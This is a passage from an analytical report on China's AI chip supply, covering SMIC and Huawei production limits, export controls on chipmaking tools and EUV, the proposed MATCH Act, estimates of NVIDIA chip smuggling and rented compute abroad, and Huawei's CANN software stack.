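The much higher numbers in circulation usually describe something other than expected output. Patel and colleagues wrote that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM for every die, which shows how much the memory shortage limits Huawei's production. They also claimed that 20,000 wafers a month could produce millions of Ascend dies a month, which cannot be right for dies of the 910C's size. That many wafers hold only 1.6 million such dies and would yield 280,000 good ones at 14 per wafer.

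China's own targets for factories lead to even larger numbers. If SMIC reached 100,000 wafers a month and used them all for the 950, it could make

100,000 × 25 × 12 = 30 million chips a year

before packaging losses. These would be worth about 15 million H100-equivalents, but as 950DTs they would need 120 million stacks of HBM, 60 times what Patel and colleagues expected from CXMT in 2026. Tom's Hardware reports a further goal of 500,000 wafers a month by 2030, which only makes sense for AI if memory production grows just as dramatically.

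Other optimistic forecasts are about market share. *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*, from Tom's Hardware, reports a forecast by analysts, and Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, reports that the two companies are set to dominate sales for AI servers in China. Both forecasts could come true without contradicting Epoch AI. The US and Chinese governments between them keep most of NVIDIA's chips out of China, so Chinese designers could win 90% of their home market while producing less than 5% as much computing power as NVIDIA.

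## Whether China can replace foreign chipmaking tools

SMIC makes its AI chips mostly on machines from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. Chinese companies now sell good tools for several manufacturing steps, especially etching and cleaning, but none yet sells a lithography machine that can print 7 nm-class chips in volume. SMIC can keep running for years on the foreign machines it owns if it can maintain them, but it cannot yet equip a new advanced production line with Chinese tools alone.

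### Who restricts which machines

American controls depend on both the machine and the buyer. Since October 2022, exporters have needed a licence for listed tools, and for almost any American item bound for a Chinese factory that makes logic chips at the 16/14 nm generation or newer. The same rule barred Americans from servicing those factories without a licence, and the big American toolmakers withdrew their engineers within days. In December 2024 BIS controlled 24 more kinds of tool and added 140 organisations to the Entity List. One was Naura, China's largest toolmaker (Rhodium Group, *Sanctions Tracker*, 2024).

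Dutch and Japanese export controls mainly cover the machines themselves. The Netherlands has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China. Since September 2023 it has also required licences for the more advanced immersion DUV machines, which hold a film of water between lens and wafer to print finer lines. A year later it extended the requirement to two older models. Japan has required licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment since July 2023.

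Because of these differences, Dutch and Japanese engineers can often maintain machines in factories where an American would need a licence. When BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to foreign-made tools in December 2024, it exempted the Netherlands and Japan. Listing individual factories also leaves gaps. SemiAnalysis reported in 2024 that a bridge for carrying wafers joined a listed SMIC factory in Shanghai to an unlisted one.

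Suppliers in other countries also gained from American export restrictions. *The impact of the US-China chip ban on third parties* (Klement, 2026) summarises a European Commission study, which found that American chip exports to China fell by 22% to 36% after 2020 and that companies elsewhere filled much of the gap.

### Printing 7 nm-class circuits without EUV

A single exposure cannot print lines closer together than about

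0.5 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. For the two kinds of machine, the limits are

Immersion DUV: 0.5 × 193 nm ÷ 1.35 ≈ 71 nm

EUV: 0.5 × 13.5 nm ÷ 0.33 ≈ 20 nm

Factories stay a little above the limit, at about 76 nm for immersion DUV. The two finest wiring layers that Ahmad and Wagner measured in SMIC's N+3 process have spacings of 38 nm and 32.5 nm. SMIC could get the first by halving what the machine prints, but for the second it has to divide the printed spacing by four:

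1. The machine prints lines 130 nm apart.
2. The factory coats them with a thin film and etches most of it away, leaving film only on the two sides of each line.
3. It removes the original lines. The film remains as twice as many lines, 65 nm apart.
4. It repeats the second and third steps, which gives lines 32.5 nm apart.
5. Further exposures cut the lines wherever the circuit needs a gap.

For less regular patterns, a factory splits one layer between two or more exposures and prints the second set of shapes in the gaps left by the first. It has to align the exposures to within a few nanometres, or some wires end up too close to their neighbours.

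TSMC made its first 7 nm chips this way in 2018, so the method is not new. But TSMC moved to EUV for its next generations because the extra steps are expensive. ASML once counted 34 critical exposures for a 7 nm chip made only with immersion DUV, and nine with EUV. Each additional exposure brings its own etching, cleaning and measurement, and another chance of a defect. If each of the 25 extra exposures spoiled 1% of the dies (an illustrative number), the share that survived them all would be

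0.99²⁵ ≈ 78%

The Financial Times reported in 2024 that SMIC charged 40% to 50% more than TSMC for comparable processes. SMIC has also repeatedly run foreign machines beyond their rated specifications, according to *The Chip War with China Is Failing* (Foreign Policy In Focus). Making denser chips with DUV would take still more steps, and Epoch AI expects SMIC's chips to get no denser than a 5 nm equivalent this decade.

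The extra exposures do not mean that SMIC is short of lithography machines. Suppose one handles 200 wafers an hour and runs 80% of the time. At 34 exposures per wafer, it can process

200 × 24 × 30 × 0.8 ÷ 34 ≈ 3,400 wafers a month

so 18 machines could support the 60,000 wafers a month that SemiAnalysis forecast for SMIC in 2026. Even if SMIC needs four times as many, because N+3 takes more exposures and its machines stand idle more often, that is about 70. AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, puts China's DUV fleet at several hundred. Many of those machines print older chips, and not all use immersion. Still, AEI is probably right that the fleet can print millions of high-end dies in 2026.

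### What China has bought

China spent $49.6 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from $36.6 billion in 2023, according to the industry association SEMI. Huawei accounted for $7.3 billion of the 2024 total, or about 15%. The House Select Committee on China found that the five largest foreign toolmakers sold $38 billion of equipment to China in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. If the two counts are comparable, those five companies supplied about three quarters of the equipment China bought that year.

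Some of China's purchases of foreign chipmaking tools were stockpiling. ASML's revenue from China rose from €2.9 billion in 2022 to €10.2 billion in 2024, or from 14% to 36% of its total. Imports surged before the Dutch restrictions took full effect at the start of 2024. In November 2023, China imported about $760 million of Dutch lithography machines, more than ten times as much as a year earlier, according to customs data.

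China's share of ASML's revenue has since fallen, to about 20% in 2026, according to 凤凰网's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). But ASML's total revenue has grown, so the lower share understates how much China still buys. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that a proposed American law would threaten up to $9 billion in sales, about three times what ASML earned in China in 2022.

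In early 2025, China's overall investment in chips fell slightly, while its spending on chipmaking tools rose by more than 53%, according to The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire*.

### Chinese toolmakers

Sales are a better measure of Chinese toolmakers' progress than exhibitions, because a factory that keeps buying the same tool has found that it works. In 2024, Naura had revenue of 29.8 billion yuan, and AMEC, the leading Chinese maker of etching machines, had 9.1 billion. Their combined revenue was about $5.4 billion, or 11% of what China spent on chipmaking equipment. Their true share is a little lower because Naura also sells other products.

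| Step | Foreign leaders | Chinese suppliers | State of the Chinese tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Etching | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | AMEC, Naura | Volume production, including some advanced uses |
| Deposition | Applied Materials, Lam Research | Naura, Piotech | Volume production, mainly for older processes |
| Cleaning | Screen, Tokyo Electron | ACM Research, Naura | Volume production |
| Inspection and measurement | KLA | Skyverse, SiCarrier | Small sales, far behind at advanced nodes |
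| Older DUV lithography | ASML, Nikon, Canon | SMEE | Small numbers, roughly 90 nm class |
| Immersion DUV lithography | ASML, Nikon | Yuliangsheng, SMEE | Prototypes and trials |
| EUV lithography | ASML | Huawei and state institutes | Prototype that has made no working chips |

Chinese toolmakers have had their clearest success in etching. TSMC used etching machines from China's AMEC in advanced factories, though Nikkei reported in 2025 that TSMC was removing Chinese tools from its 2 nm lines to avoid trouble with the US government. Etching machines are also easier to introduce gradually, since a factory can try one on a single step and keep foreign machines for the rest.

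Inspection tools are harder to replace because they have to find defects a few nanometres across on a 300 mm wafer, quickly enough not to hold up production. SMIC needs them more than a foundry with EUV would, because each extra exposure has to be measured against the one before. It depends on these tools as well as the lithography tools that AEI focuses on. Without good measurement, SMIC could keep printing wafers but would struggle to improve its yield.

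SiCarrier, a Shenzhen company with close ties to Huawei, is trying to supply nearly every type of chipmaking tool. At a Shanghai trade fair in March 2025, it showed about 30 tools for steps ranging from etching to inspection. But tools shown at a fair may be years from use in production, and SiCarrier has published no sales figures showing how many customers have bought them.

Chinese lithography machines are far behind foreign ones. In September 2024 China's industry ministry promoted a domestic machine, from a maker it did not name, that could print 65 nm features with alignment errors of up to 8 nm. ASML's older immersion machines keep errors to about 2.5 nm. An 8 nm error would be a quarter of the spacing in SMIC's finest wiring, so this machine could not do the multipatterning described above.

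Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai start-up linked to SiCarrier, has a more promising design. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that SMIC was testing the start-up's immersion DUV machine, which is meant for 28 nm chips but could in principle make 7 nm chips with multipatterning. Most of its parts were Chinese, though some came from abroad. The newspaper did not expect SMIC to use it in production before 2027. Reuters later found that state-affiliated buyers had ordered Chinese lithography machines and parts worth about 850 million yuan (some $120 million) in 2025, which is less than the price of two ASML immersion machines.

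Beijing is making sure its toolmakers have customers. Reuters reported in December 2025 that officials were requiring chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from Chinese companies, with exceptions for advanced lines where no domestic tool was good enough. Older lines, which make mature chips, are a large market. Chinese capacity for these chips grew four times as fast as world demand between 2014 and 2025 and is now about half the global total, according to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. Chinese toolmakers such as Naura and AMEC can improve their tools on these lines before trying to sell them for 7 nm production.

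A Chinese tool may still contain foreign valves, pumps, lasers or optics. The Republic of Agora (2024) distinguishes evading American controls from removing American technology altogether. A factory can remove American technology by switching to a Japanese supplier, which makes it less dependent on the United States but no less dependent on foreign suppliers.

### The EUV prototype

China has a prototype EUV machine, but nobody is known to have made a working chip with it. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team including former ASML engineers had finished it in Shenzhen early that year. It filled nearly a whole factory floor and could generate EUV light. Huawei coordinated the project, which used parts from older ASML machines bought second-hand.

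Extreme ultraviolet light is difficult both to generate and to focus. In ASML's machines, a laser hits droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second, and the hot vapour gives off light at a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and focus the light with mirrors, which the German company Zeiss polishes to within a fraction of a nanometre. Reuters reported that the Chinese team was struggling to match these optics.

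The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. ASML had its first EUV prototype in 2001, but EUV did not enter high-volume chipmaking until 2019. The Chinese team should need less time because it knows that the design works and has ASML machines to copy. Even if it produces a working chip in 2028, it would still have to get many machines running reliably, day and night, at a tolerable cost.

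### Chip-design software

Synopsys, Cadence and the largely American software business of Siemens control more than 70% of China's market for chip-design software, according to the state news agency Xinhua. In late May 2025 BIS told them they needed licences to sell to China. It dropped the requirement in early July, as part of the deal that eased China's exports of rare earths.

The restriction was too brief to test whether Chinese designers could manage without American design software. Installed copies generally keep working until their licences run out, but designers lose updates and technical support. Huawei, which has lacked legal access for years, announced in 2023 that it and its partners had developed tools for designing chips at 14 nm and above. It has since designed 7 nm-class chips, though outsiders don't know how much of that work it did with Chinese software.

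Design software is probably easier to replace than lithography. A Chinese company can improve it without importing parts, and pirated copies are easy to smuggle. The software depends on SMIC's design kits, but SMIC can supply those to the Chinese company Empyrean as well as to an American company.

### Foreign-owned factories in China

Figures for China's chipmaking equipment purchases include foreign-owned factories. TSMC makes 16 nm and 28 nm chips in Nanjing, Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an, and SK Hynix has memory plants in Wuxi and Dalian. Some of the machines counted as Chinese purchases therefore add nothing to the capacity of SMIC or Huawei.

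BIS used to let these companies import American tools under standing permissions. At the end of 2025, it replaced those permissions with annual licences for 2026, including one for TSMC's Nanjing factory. The factories can keep running, but BIS can now reconsider their access to American tools every year. The November 2026 chip rule probably also limits the 16 nm chips that TSMC can make in Nanjing for Chinese designers, because American rules cover transfers within China.

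TSMC's Nanjing plant would be of limited use to Huawei even if the Chinese government seized it. The plant has no EUV machines, and its engineers depend on TSMC for process recipes, software and spare parts.

### Whether the controls sped up substitution

Hale (2026), in *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'*, reported in September that Chinese companies had benefited from American restrictions. The article was probably based on a policy paper that Yanbo Wang of the University of Hong Kong and colleagues published in *Science* that month. Huxiu, a Chinese business site, describes the paper in detail.

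Wang and colleagues followed Chinese companies that the United States put on the Entity List between 2010 and 2022. After listing, the number of scientific papers that the companies cited in their patents rose by an average of 72.3%. This rise was largest among companies that had depended most on American technology. Among companies that published research, the number of papers rose by 33.3% in Chinese journals and by 85.2% in international ones. Wang argues that a company cut off from foreign products has to work out the underlying science itself, and that the United States cannot embargo published papers.

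This is good evidence that listed companies changed how they do research, but weak evidence that they removed chokepoints. A patent that cites more physics research may never lead to a usable machine. The US government also tends to list companies that are already advancing, so some of the increase might have happened anyway. The data end in 2022, just as the main equipment controls began. In a summary of a talk at BIMSA, a mathematics institute in Beijing, Wang notes that American companies remain well ahead in their use of science.

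The main reply is that China had decided to replace foreign tools before the controls began. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* cites an official roadmap from September 2015 for replacing most imports in key industries by 2025. The first big American restriction of this period, on the telecoms company ZTE, came in April 2018.

Naura's revenue gives a rough indication of whether the October 2022 controls changed the company's growth rate. Revenue roughly tripled from 3.3 billion yuan in 2018 to 9.7 billion in 2021, then tripled again to 29.8 billion in 2024. The controls therefore did not obviously change the growth rate, though growing that fast from a larger base is harder. The restrictions on ZTE and Huawei had also given Chinese factories a reason to try domestic tools before 2022.

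Both sides can be partly right. Beijing wanted to replace foreign tools from 2015, but SMIC had little commercial reason to risk its yield on an unproven Chinese machine while it could buy a better foreign one. The controls gave it a reason. They also kept EUV machines out of SMIC's factories, and no Chinese policy could have made up for that by 2026. *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner, 2026) concludes that controls can delay China but cannot secure a lasting American lead without investment at home.

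### The MATCH Act

Members of Congress from both parties want to close the gaps between American and allied export controls with the MATCH Act. The House bill dates from 2 April 2026, and the Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April (AIP, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*, 2026). Sponsors of the Senate companion bill argue that Beijing easily gets round controls on individual companies through front companies, and that American toolmakers face stricter rules than their allied competitors (Senate Democrats, *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*).

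As introduced, the MATCH Act would ban exports of DUV lithography machines to all of China and name five Chinese chip companies for tighter restrictions. Allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls before Washington extended the foreign direct product rule to their machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. A draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) would also require officials to seek allied licence requirements for servicing machines at covered factories, with a policy of refusing applications. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* says a statute would be much harder to relax than today's rules, which an administration can change alone.

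The bill has not become law. Supporters have attached it to the annual defence bill, which Congress hopes to pass before the end of the year. But in early December Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, called the attached measure too broad and said it might have to wait until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). The Dutch trade minister was about to travel to Washington to argue against it.

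EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026) describes the Dutch government's opposition to limits on both sales and servicing. The government insists on deciding for itself what Dutch companies may export. ASML argues that a ban would speed up Chinese toolmaking, but it also stands to lose billions in sales.

Some evidence supports the sponsors' view that allies matter. *Export controls work differently when trading partners act together* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a working paper by the economists Jingting Fan, Kyle Handley and Nuno Limão. In their trade model, coordinated controls cut a target's imports of controlled goods substantially more than American controls alone. The model covers controlled goods in general, so it does not predict how quickly SMIC could find substitutes for ASML's machines.

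For AI chips, the servicing limits could matter more than the sales ban. If SMIC needs only a few dozen immersion machines for its 7 nm-class lines, it already has enough to run those lines, and a sales ban would mostly restrict expansion. Without ASML's engineers and parts, the machines would gradually drift out of alignment or break down. SMIC could take spare parts from other machines, and Chinese companies would learn to make some parts themselves, so output would probably decline over years rather than stop at once.

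## What trade statistics and investigations show about leakage

Chinese AI developers have more computing power than Huawei's chips and US-licensed chips can together provide. Some of the extra comes from NVIDIA chips smuggled into China, and some from chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted NVIDIA chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. If so, those chips probably have more total computing power than all the Ascend chips Huawei makes in 2026. The estimate is uncertain, and court cases account for only a small share of the chips.

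### Mirror statistics

Every export is also an import, so two customs offices should record the same shipment. Economists compare the two records, which they call mirror statistics, to look for smuggling and tax evasion. The records never match exactly. Importers usually add freight and insurance to the value, and goods that leave in December may arrive in January.

Much larger differences arise when goods pass through a third country. Suppose a Taiwanese factory sells a server to a company in Malaysia for $400,000, and that company sells it on to a buyer in Shanghai for $500,000:

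| Customs office | Record |
|---|---|
| Taiwan | Export to Malaysia, $400,000 |
| Malaysia | Import from Taiwan, $400,000; export to China, $500,000 |
| China | Import of Taiwanese origin, $500,000 |

When a $500,000 server made in Taiwan reaches China through a third country, Taiwan records an export to the third country, while China records an import from Taiwan. China's reported imports from Taiwan then exceed Taiwan's reported exports to China by $500,000, even though every customs declaration was truthful.

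*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), written for SemiAnalysis, finds that the value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports shipping to China. It also attributes the gap to the difference between origin and destination, and argues that many of the servers that reached China indirectly contain AI chips.

Smuggled goods can appear in official statistics because someone who brings a restricted server into China breaks American law but not necessarily Chinese law, and so may declare it. Declaring such goods has been riskier since late 2025, when Chinese customs officers began checking for NVIDIA chips that Beijing did not want, so the statistics may now miss some shipments.

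### How much the 75-fold gap proves

We can't determine from the ratio how many servers are involved. A 75-fold gap would mean $750 million of Chinese imports if Taiwanese companies shipped $10 million of servers directly to China, and about $11 billion if they shipped $150 million. Hong Kong also adds to the gap because it has its own customs service. Taiwan may record a server that travels through Hong Kong to Shenzhen as an export to Hong Kong, even if the trade is legal.

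The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which China can buy freely. Nanos and colleagues use prices to distinguish these from AI servers. A server with eight recent NVIDIA chips costs several hundred thousand dollars, while an ordinary one might cost $20,000 (an illustrative price). In the figures for Malaysia and Indonesia, the average server is worth $350,000 to $450,000. That average rose steeply in 2026 and is now higher than the average for servers going to the United States.

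An average can hide a mixture, such as a few very expensive racks among hundreds of cheap machines. But the mixture affects the number of AI servers much more than their total value. If the average is $400,000 and ordinary servers cost $20,000, then even if nearly every machine were ordinary, those machines would account for at most

$20,000 ÷ $400,000 = 5%

of the value. If the memory shortage has pushed the price of an ordinary server to $50,000, the limit is still only 12.5%.

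A shipment recorded as one expensive server may not be an AI server, because an importer might declare a rack of 20 ordinary servers as one unit. Malaysia and Indonesia are also building their own AI data centres, so imports of expensive servers to those countries don't show that chips are reaching China unless the servers are re-exported there.

Nanos and colleagues put the trade at $11 billion or more in 2026, and say that many of the servers are direct imports into China at prices that indicate AI chips. Some of these imports could be legal, because NVIDIA reported up to $3.3 billion of licensed sales to China between May and October. If the $11 billion included all of those chips, in servers that cost one and a half times as much as the chips, about $6 billion would remain. The statistics are therefore good evidence of a large trade in restricted chips, but $11 billion is less clearly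 a minimum than SemiAnalysis suggests.

### Estimates of the number of smuggled chips

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion of restricted NVIDIA chips reached China between April and June 2025.

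To compare these, assume that an AI chip costs $50,000 including its share of the server, and that it needs between 1.4 kilowatts (an H100) and 2 kilowatts (a Blackwell) with cooling and networking:

| Estimate | Period | Size | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for a New American Security | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 140,000 |
| Financial Times | April to June 2025 | At least $1 billion | 20,000 |
| SemiAnalysis, trade statistics | 2026 | At least $11 billion | 220,000 |
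| SemiAnalysis, total | Not specified | More than 1.5 gigawatts | 750,000 to 1.1 million |

At the rate the Financial Times found, smugglers would have brought in about 80,000 chips in 2025. That would put the three-year total at about 440,000, roughly half of SemiAnalysis's figure.

Analysts at SemiAnalysis consistently see more GPUs leaving the countries that make them than they can find in data centres outside China, which they treat as evidence of diversion. They believe re-exports from the United States are the largest source of diverted chips, but share the details only with paying clients.

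A chip counted as missing in this way may be in a warehouse, in transit or in an unannounced data centre. The 600,000 H200s that Reuters' sources said were waiting in Hong Kong would need about 0.84 gigawatts. If the 1.5 gigawatts included them, they would account for more than half of it.

The total is still plausible. Servers worth $11 billion are a large quantity for China, but they equal only about a tenth of NVIDIA's data-centre revenue in the three months to October 2026, which was about $109 billion.

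### Huang's testimony

NVIDIA used to dispute that smuggling was a real problem. In 2025 Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and pointed out that a Blackwell rack weighs nearly two tons. However, a server with eight H100s weighs only about 130 kilograms. The company also argued that data centres built from smuggled chips would fail without its support. But Reuters found repair shops in Shenzhen that year, including one that was fixing up to 500 NVIDIA AI chips a month.

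NVIDIA's Jensen Huang answered questions under oath from two House committees on 1 December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026) reports that he had seen accounts of chip smuggling, did not deny it and called it a "complex problem". He would not say whether he stood by his 2025 remark.

Huang told Congress he could not recall how many chips NVIDIA had sold to Megaspeed, how much revenue the sales had brought in or why they had stopped. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) counts 138 answers of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know". The chairmen want new export controls before the end of the year and chose excerpts that support their case, but they also published the full transcript.

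Huang still maintains that NVIDIA broke no American law (Combs, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang delivers opening statement at first US congressional hearing*). Two days after the House interview, he appeared before the Senate Banking Committee, where senators from both parties asked about smuggling and remote access (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

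The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026) says that in 2025 Teter might not have seen a failure to locate up to 50 Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling. Fifty chips matter little, but if NVIDIA applied the same tolerance to a thousand customers, up to 50,000 smuggled chips could go unnoticed.

### What prosecutors have charged

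Indictments cover less than market estimates do, but they describe specific orders, and prosecutors will have to prove the allegations. The largest case involves about $2.5 billion worth of servers, according to *CEO linked to Megaspeed charged with conspiring to divert Nvidia chips* (2026).

| Defendants | Alleged quantity | Approximate chips | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang and Shuwei Shao | $2.5 billion of servers | 50,000 | Liaw and Chang charged in March 2026, Shao in December |
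| Greg Lui | More than $300 million of servers | 6,000 | Charged in October 2026 |
| Alan Hao Hsu and his company | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s, including attempted exports | 3,000 | Guilty pleas announced in December 2025 |
| Four defendants in Florida | 400 A100s, plus later shipments that agents stopped | 400 | Charged in November 2025 |

The chip numbers are again based on $50,000 per chip, except for the A100s. The details of Lui's case come from the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026).

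These cases add up to roughly $3 billion and 60,000 chips, or 5% to 8% of the chips in SemiAnalysis's total. By 17 November the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six investigations. Actual leakage could be higher than the total from these cases, which excludes smuggling that prosecutors haven't found, but that total could also shrink because some defendants may be acquitted.

Prosecutors in the largest case also allege that the defendants deceived American inspectors about servers that had already gone to China. If that is true, passing an inspection is poor evidence that chips stayed where they were supposed to be.

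### Megaspeed

Official documents give dates for the government's investigation of Megaspeed, but not the number of chips the company diverted, if any. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), the Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. It asked NVIDIA for sales records in May 2025. In June, American agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation.

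The joint statement also says that NVIDIA put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, but Teter testified that he ordered the block in October. Nobody has publicly explained the four-month gap, during which NVIDIA may still have been selling to a company under investigation.

On 23 November 2026 BIS moved to put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List, and it will normally refuse licences to supply them. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion in the rule but did not say that any took place.

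On 8 December, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced charges against Shao. Prosecutors allege that he used his companies to hide that Megaspeed and customers in China were behind his orders, and that some of those customers had ties to the Chinese military. One of his companies develops parts for Chinese missiles and radar, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Megaspeed is not one of the three defendants.

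Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It told the Associated Press in November that Alice Huang had left in August 2025 and that it had hired outside lawyers to investigate (黃, 2026, *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查*). Reports that she worked for Chinese intelligence also remain unproven, and Beijing rejects them.

*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and NVIDIA, enough for about 240,000 chips at $50,000 each. These purchases alone don't show that chips were diverted. If Megaspeed kept them in South-East Asia and rented them to Chinese companies, that was generally legal until November. Adding the $12 billion to estimates of smuggling would therefore combine two kinds of leakage, smuggling and rental, and might count some chips twice.

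### Computing power rented abroad

No government publishes how much computing power Chinese companies rent, but press reports describe individual deals. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, would use about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia. The Financial Times reported that Tencent had access to about 15,000 in Japan. In March 2026 the Journal reported that ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 in Malaysia.

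A B200, a common Blackwell chip, has a TPP of about 36,000, so 334 of them are enough to cross the November rule's limit of 12 million. INF Tech's deal would be about seven times the limit, Tencent's 45 times and ByteDance's 108 times. At 2.27 H100-equivalents per chip, the three deals together come to

53,300 × 2.27 ≈ 121,000 H100-equivalents

or about 14% of Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's entire output in 2026. The real total for rented chips must be higher, since these are only deals that reporters found.

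Rhodium Group models renting, smuggling and licensed H200s together. For 2027, it puts the computing power installed in the United States at 7 times what Chinese companies can use if Washington lets them rent through American cloud companies. If Washington instead enforces its controls on renting and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences, the ratio is 12. Assuming the American total is the same in both cases, Chinese companies would lose

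1 − 7 ÷ 12 ≈ 42%

of their computing power. Rhodium does not divide that loss among the three sources, but it is far too large for a marginal problem.

Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies can also legally build data centres in the United States and use them from China. The November rule governs exports, so it does not cover chips that stay in America. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that a group of senators asked the Commerce Department on 12 November to deal with Chinese companies' American subsidiaries.

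### First effects in South-East Asia

The rule seems to have disrupted new projects within two weeks. Nanos and colleagues cite a Korean report that NVIDIA told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four South-East Asian countries named in the rule. Dell and Super Micro have reportedly told customers there that they cannot deliver servers the customers have already ordered. Banks have paused some loans, and data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their NVIDIA chips.

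President Trump added to the uncertainty on 20 November by saying "We're not allowing data centers to go into other countries", which is much stricter than the rule. EconoTimes reports that he gave no details and had not briefed his officials.

These early reports cover deliveries and finance. They do not show that Chinese companies have lost much of the capacity they were already renting, because the grace period for existing data centres runs until February. If operators sell their chips in a hurry, some could end up in China, so smuggling might rise for a time as renting falls.

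### Separate factories, shared chips

SemiAnalysis estimates that smuggled chips account for 1.5 gigawatts, which would equal the computing power of about 1.1 million H100s if they were all H100s, or 1.7 million if they were all Blackwells. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026. The smuggled chips arrived over several years, and SemiAnalysis's estimate may be double the true figure. Even half the estimate would be comparable to a year of Huawei's production, and it excludes chips that Chinese companies rent.

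Even if SMIC made every die in new Ascend chips, Chinese developers would therefore still rely heavily on the supply chain for American-designed chips and on Taiwan, where TSMC made nearly all of the smuggled and rented chips. A war or blockade that stopped TSMC's factories would cut off this source of computing power for China, along with the much larger supply for the United States.

Washington can reduce this shared use much faster than China can build factories, since enforcing a rule takes months and equipping a production line takes years. Huawei already has more orders than it can fill, so if enforcement works in 2027, most Chinese developers who lose access to NVIDIA chips will have less computing power, at least until Huawei gets more memory.

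## What Chinese developers run their models on

Chinese developers now use Huawei's Ascend chips to answer many user requests, but the leading developers still seem to train their best models mostly on NVIDIA hardware. The clearest exception is Meituan, a food-delivery company that says it trained a very large model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Claims about training are hard to check because developers often don't name their chips and sometimes have reasons to mislead.

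### What CANN has to replace

A language model performs a long series of operations, mostly multiplications of large tables of numbers. Each operation needs a kernel, a small program that divides the work among the chip's processing units. NVIDIA's CUDA platform includes large libraries of finished kernels and a language for writing new ones. Its compilers can merge several operations into one kernel, so the chip doesn't have to write intermediate results to memory and read them back. Another library moves data between chips, since the largest models don't fit on one. Huawei's CANN software has to provide the same functions for the company's Ascend chips.

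| Job | NVIDIA | Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| Writing kernels | CUDA C++ | AscendC |
| Moving data between chips | NCCL | HCCL |
| Replaying a recorded series of operations | CUDA Graph | ACL Graph |
| Running models written in PyTorch | Built in | torch_npu, an add-on |
| Serving models with the program vLLM | Main version | vLLM-Ascend, a separate plug-in |

Kernels are the hardest part to carry over. Each core of an Ascend 910B has one unit for multiplying matrices and two for other arithmetic, according to *ENEC* (2026), a paper on compressing models. The programmer has to keep all three busy and plan when data moves into their small local memories. In CUDA, the programmer writes code for a single thread, and the chip runs thousands of copies of it. Epoch AI notes that Huawei added hardware for this style of programming to the Ascend 950, which should make CUDA code easier to adapt.

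NVIDIA also benefits from years of feedback from AI companies, which run demanding workloads on its chips and report what is slow so that NVIDIA can fix it. Huawei wants the same help from Chinese developers, and in August 2025 it began publishing CANN's source code so that they could change it themselves.

*On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes how much work a move to Ascend can take. Yu ran two jobs on a server with 16 Ascend 910s. In one, DeepSeek's V4-Flash model graded the answers of twenty other models. In the other, Yu ran standard tests on a version that could read images. Yu had to make twelve changes to Huawei's plug-in before both jobs worked. One fault corrupted the model's output without an error message when Yu split the model into two stages on different chips. Yu also switched off two features meant to increase speed,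 and had to restart the program when chips failed under steady load.

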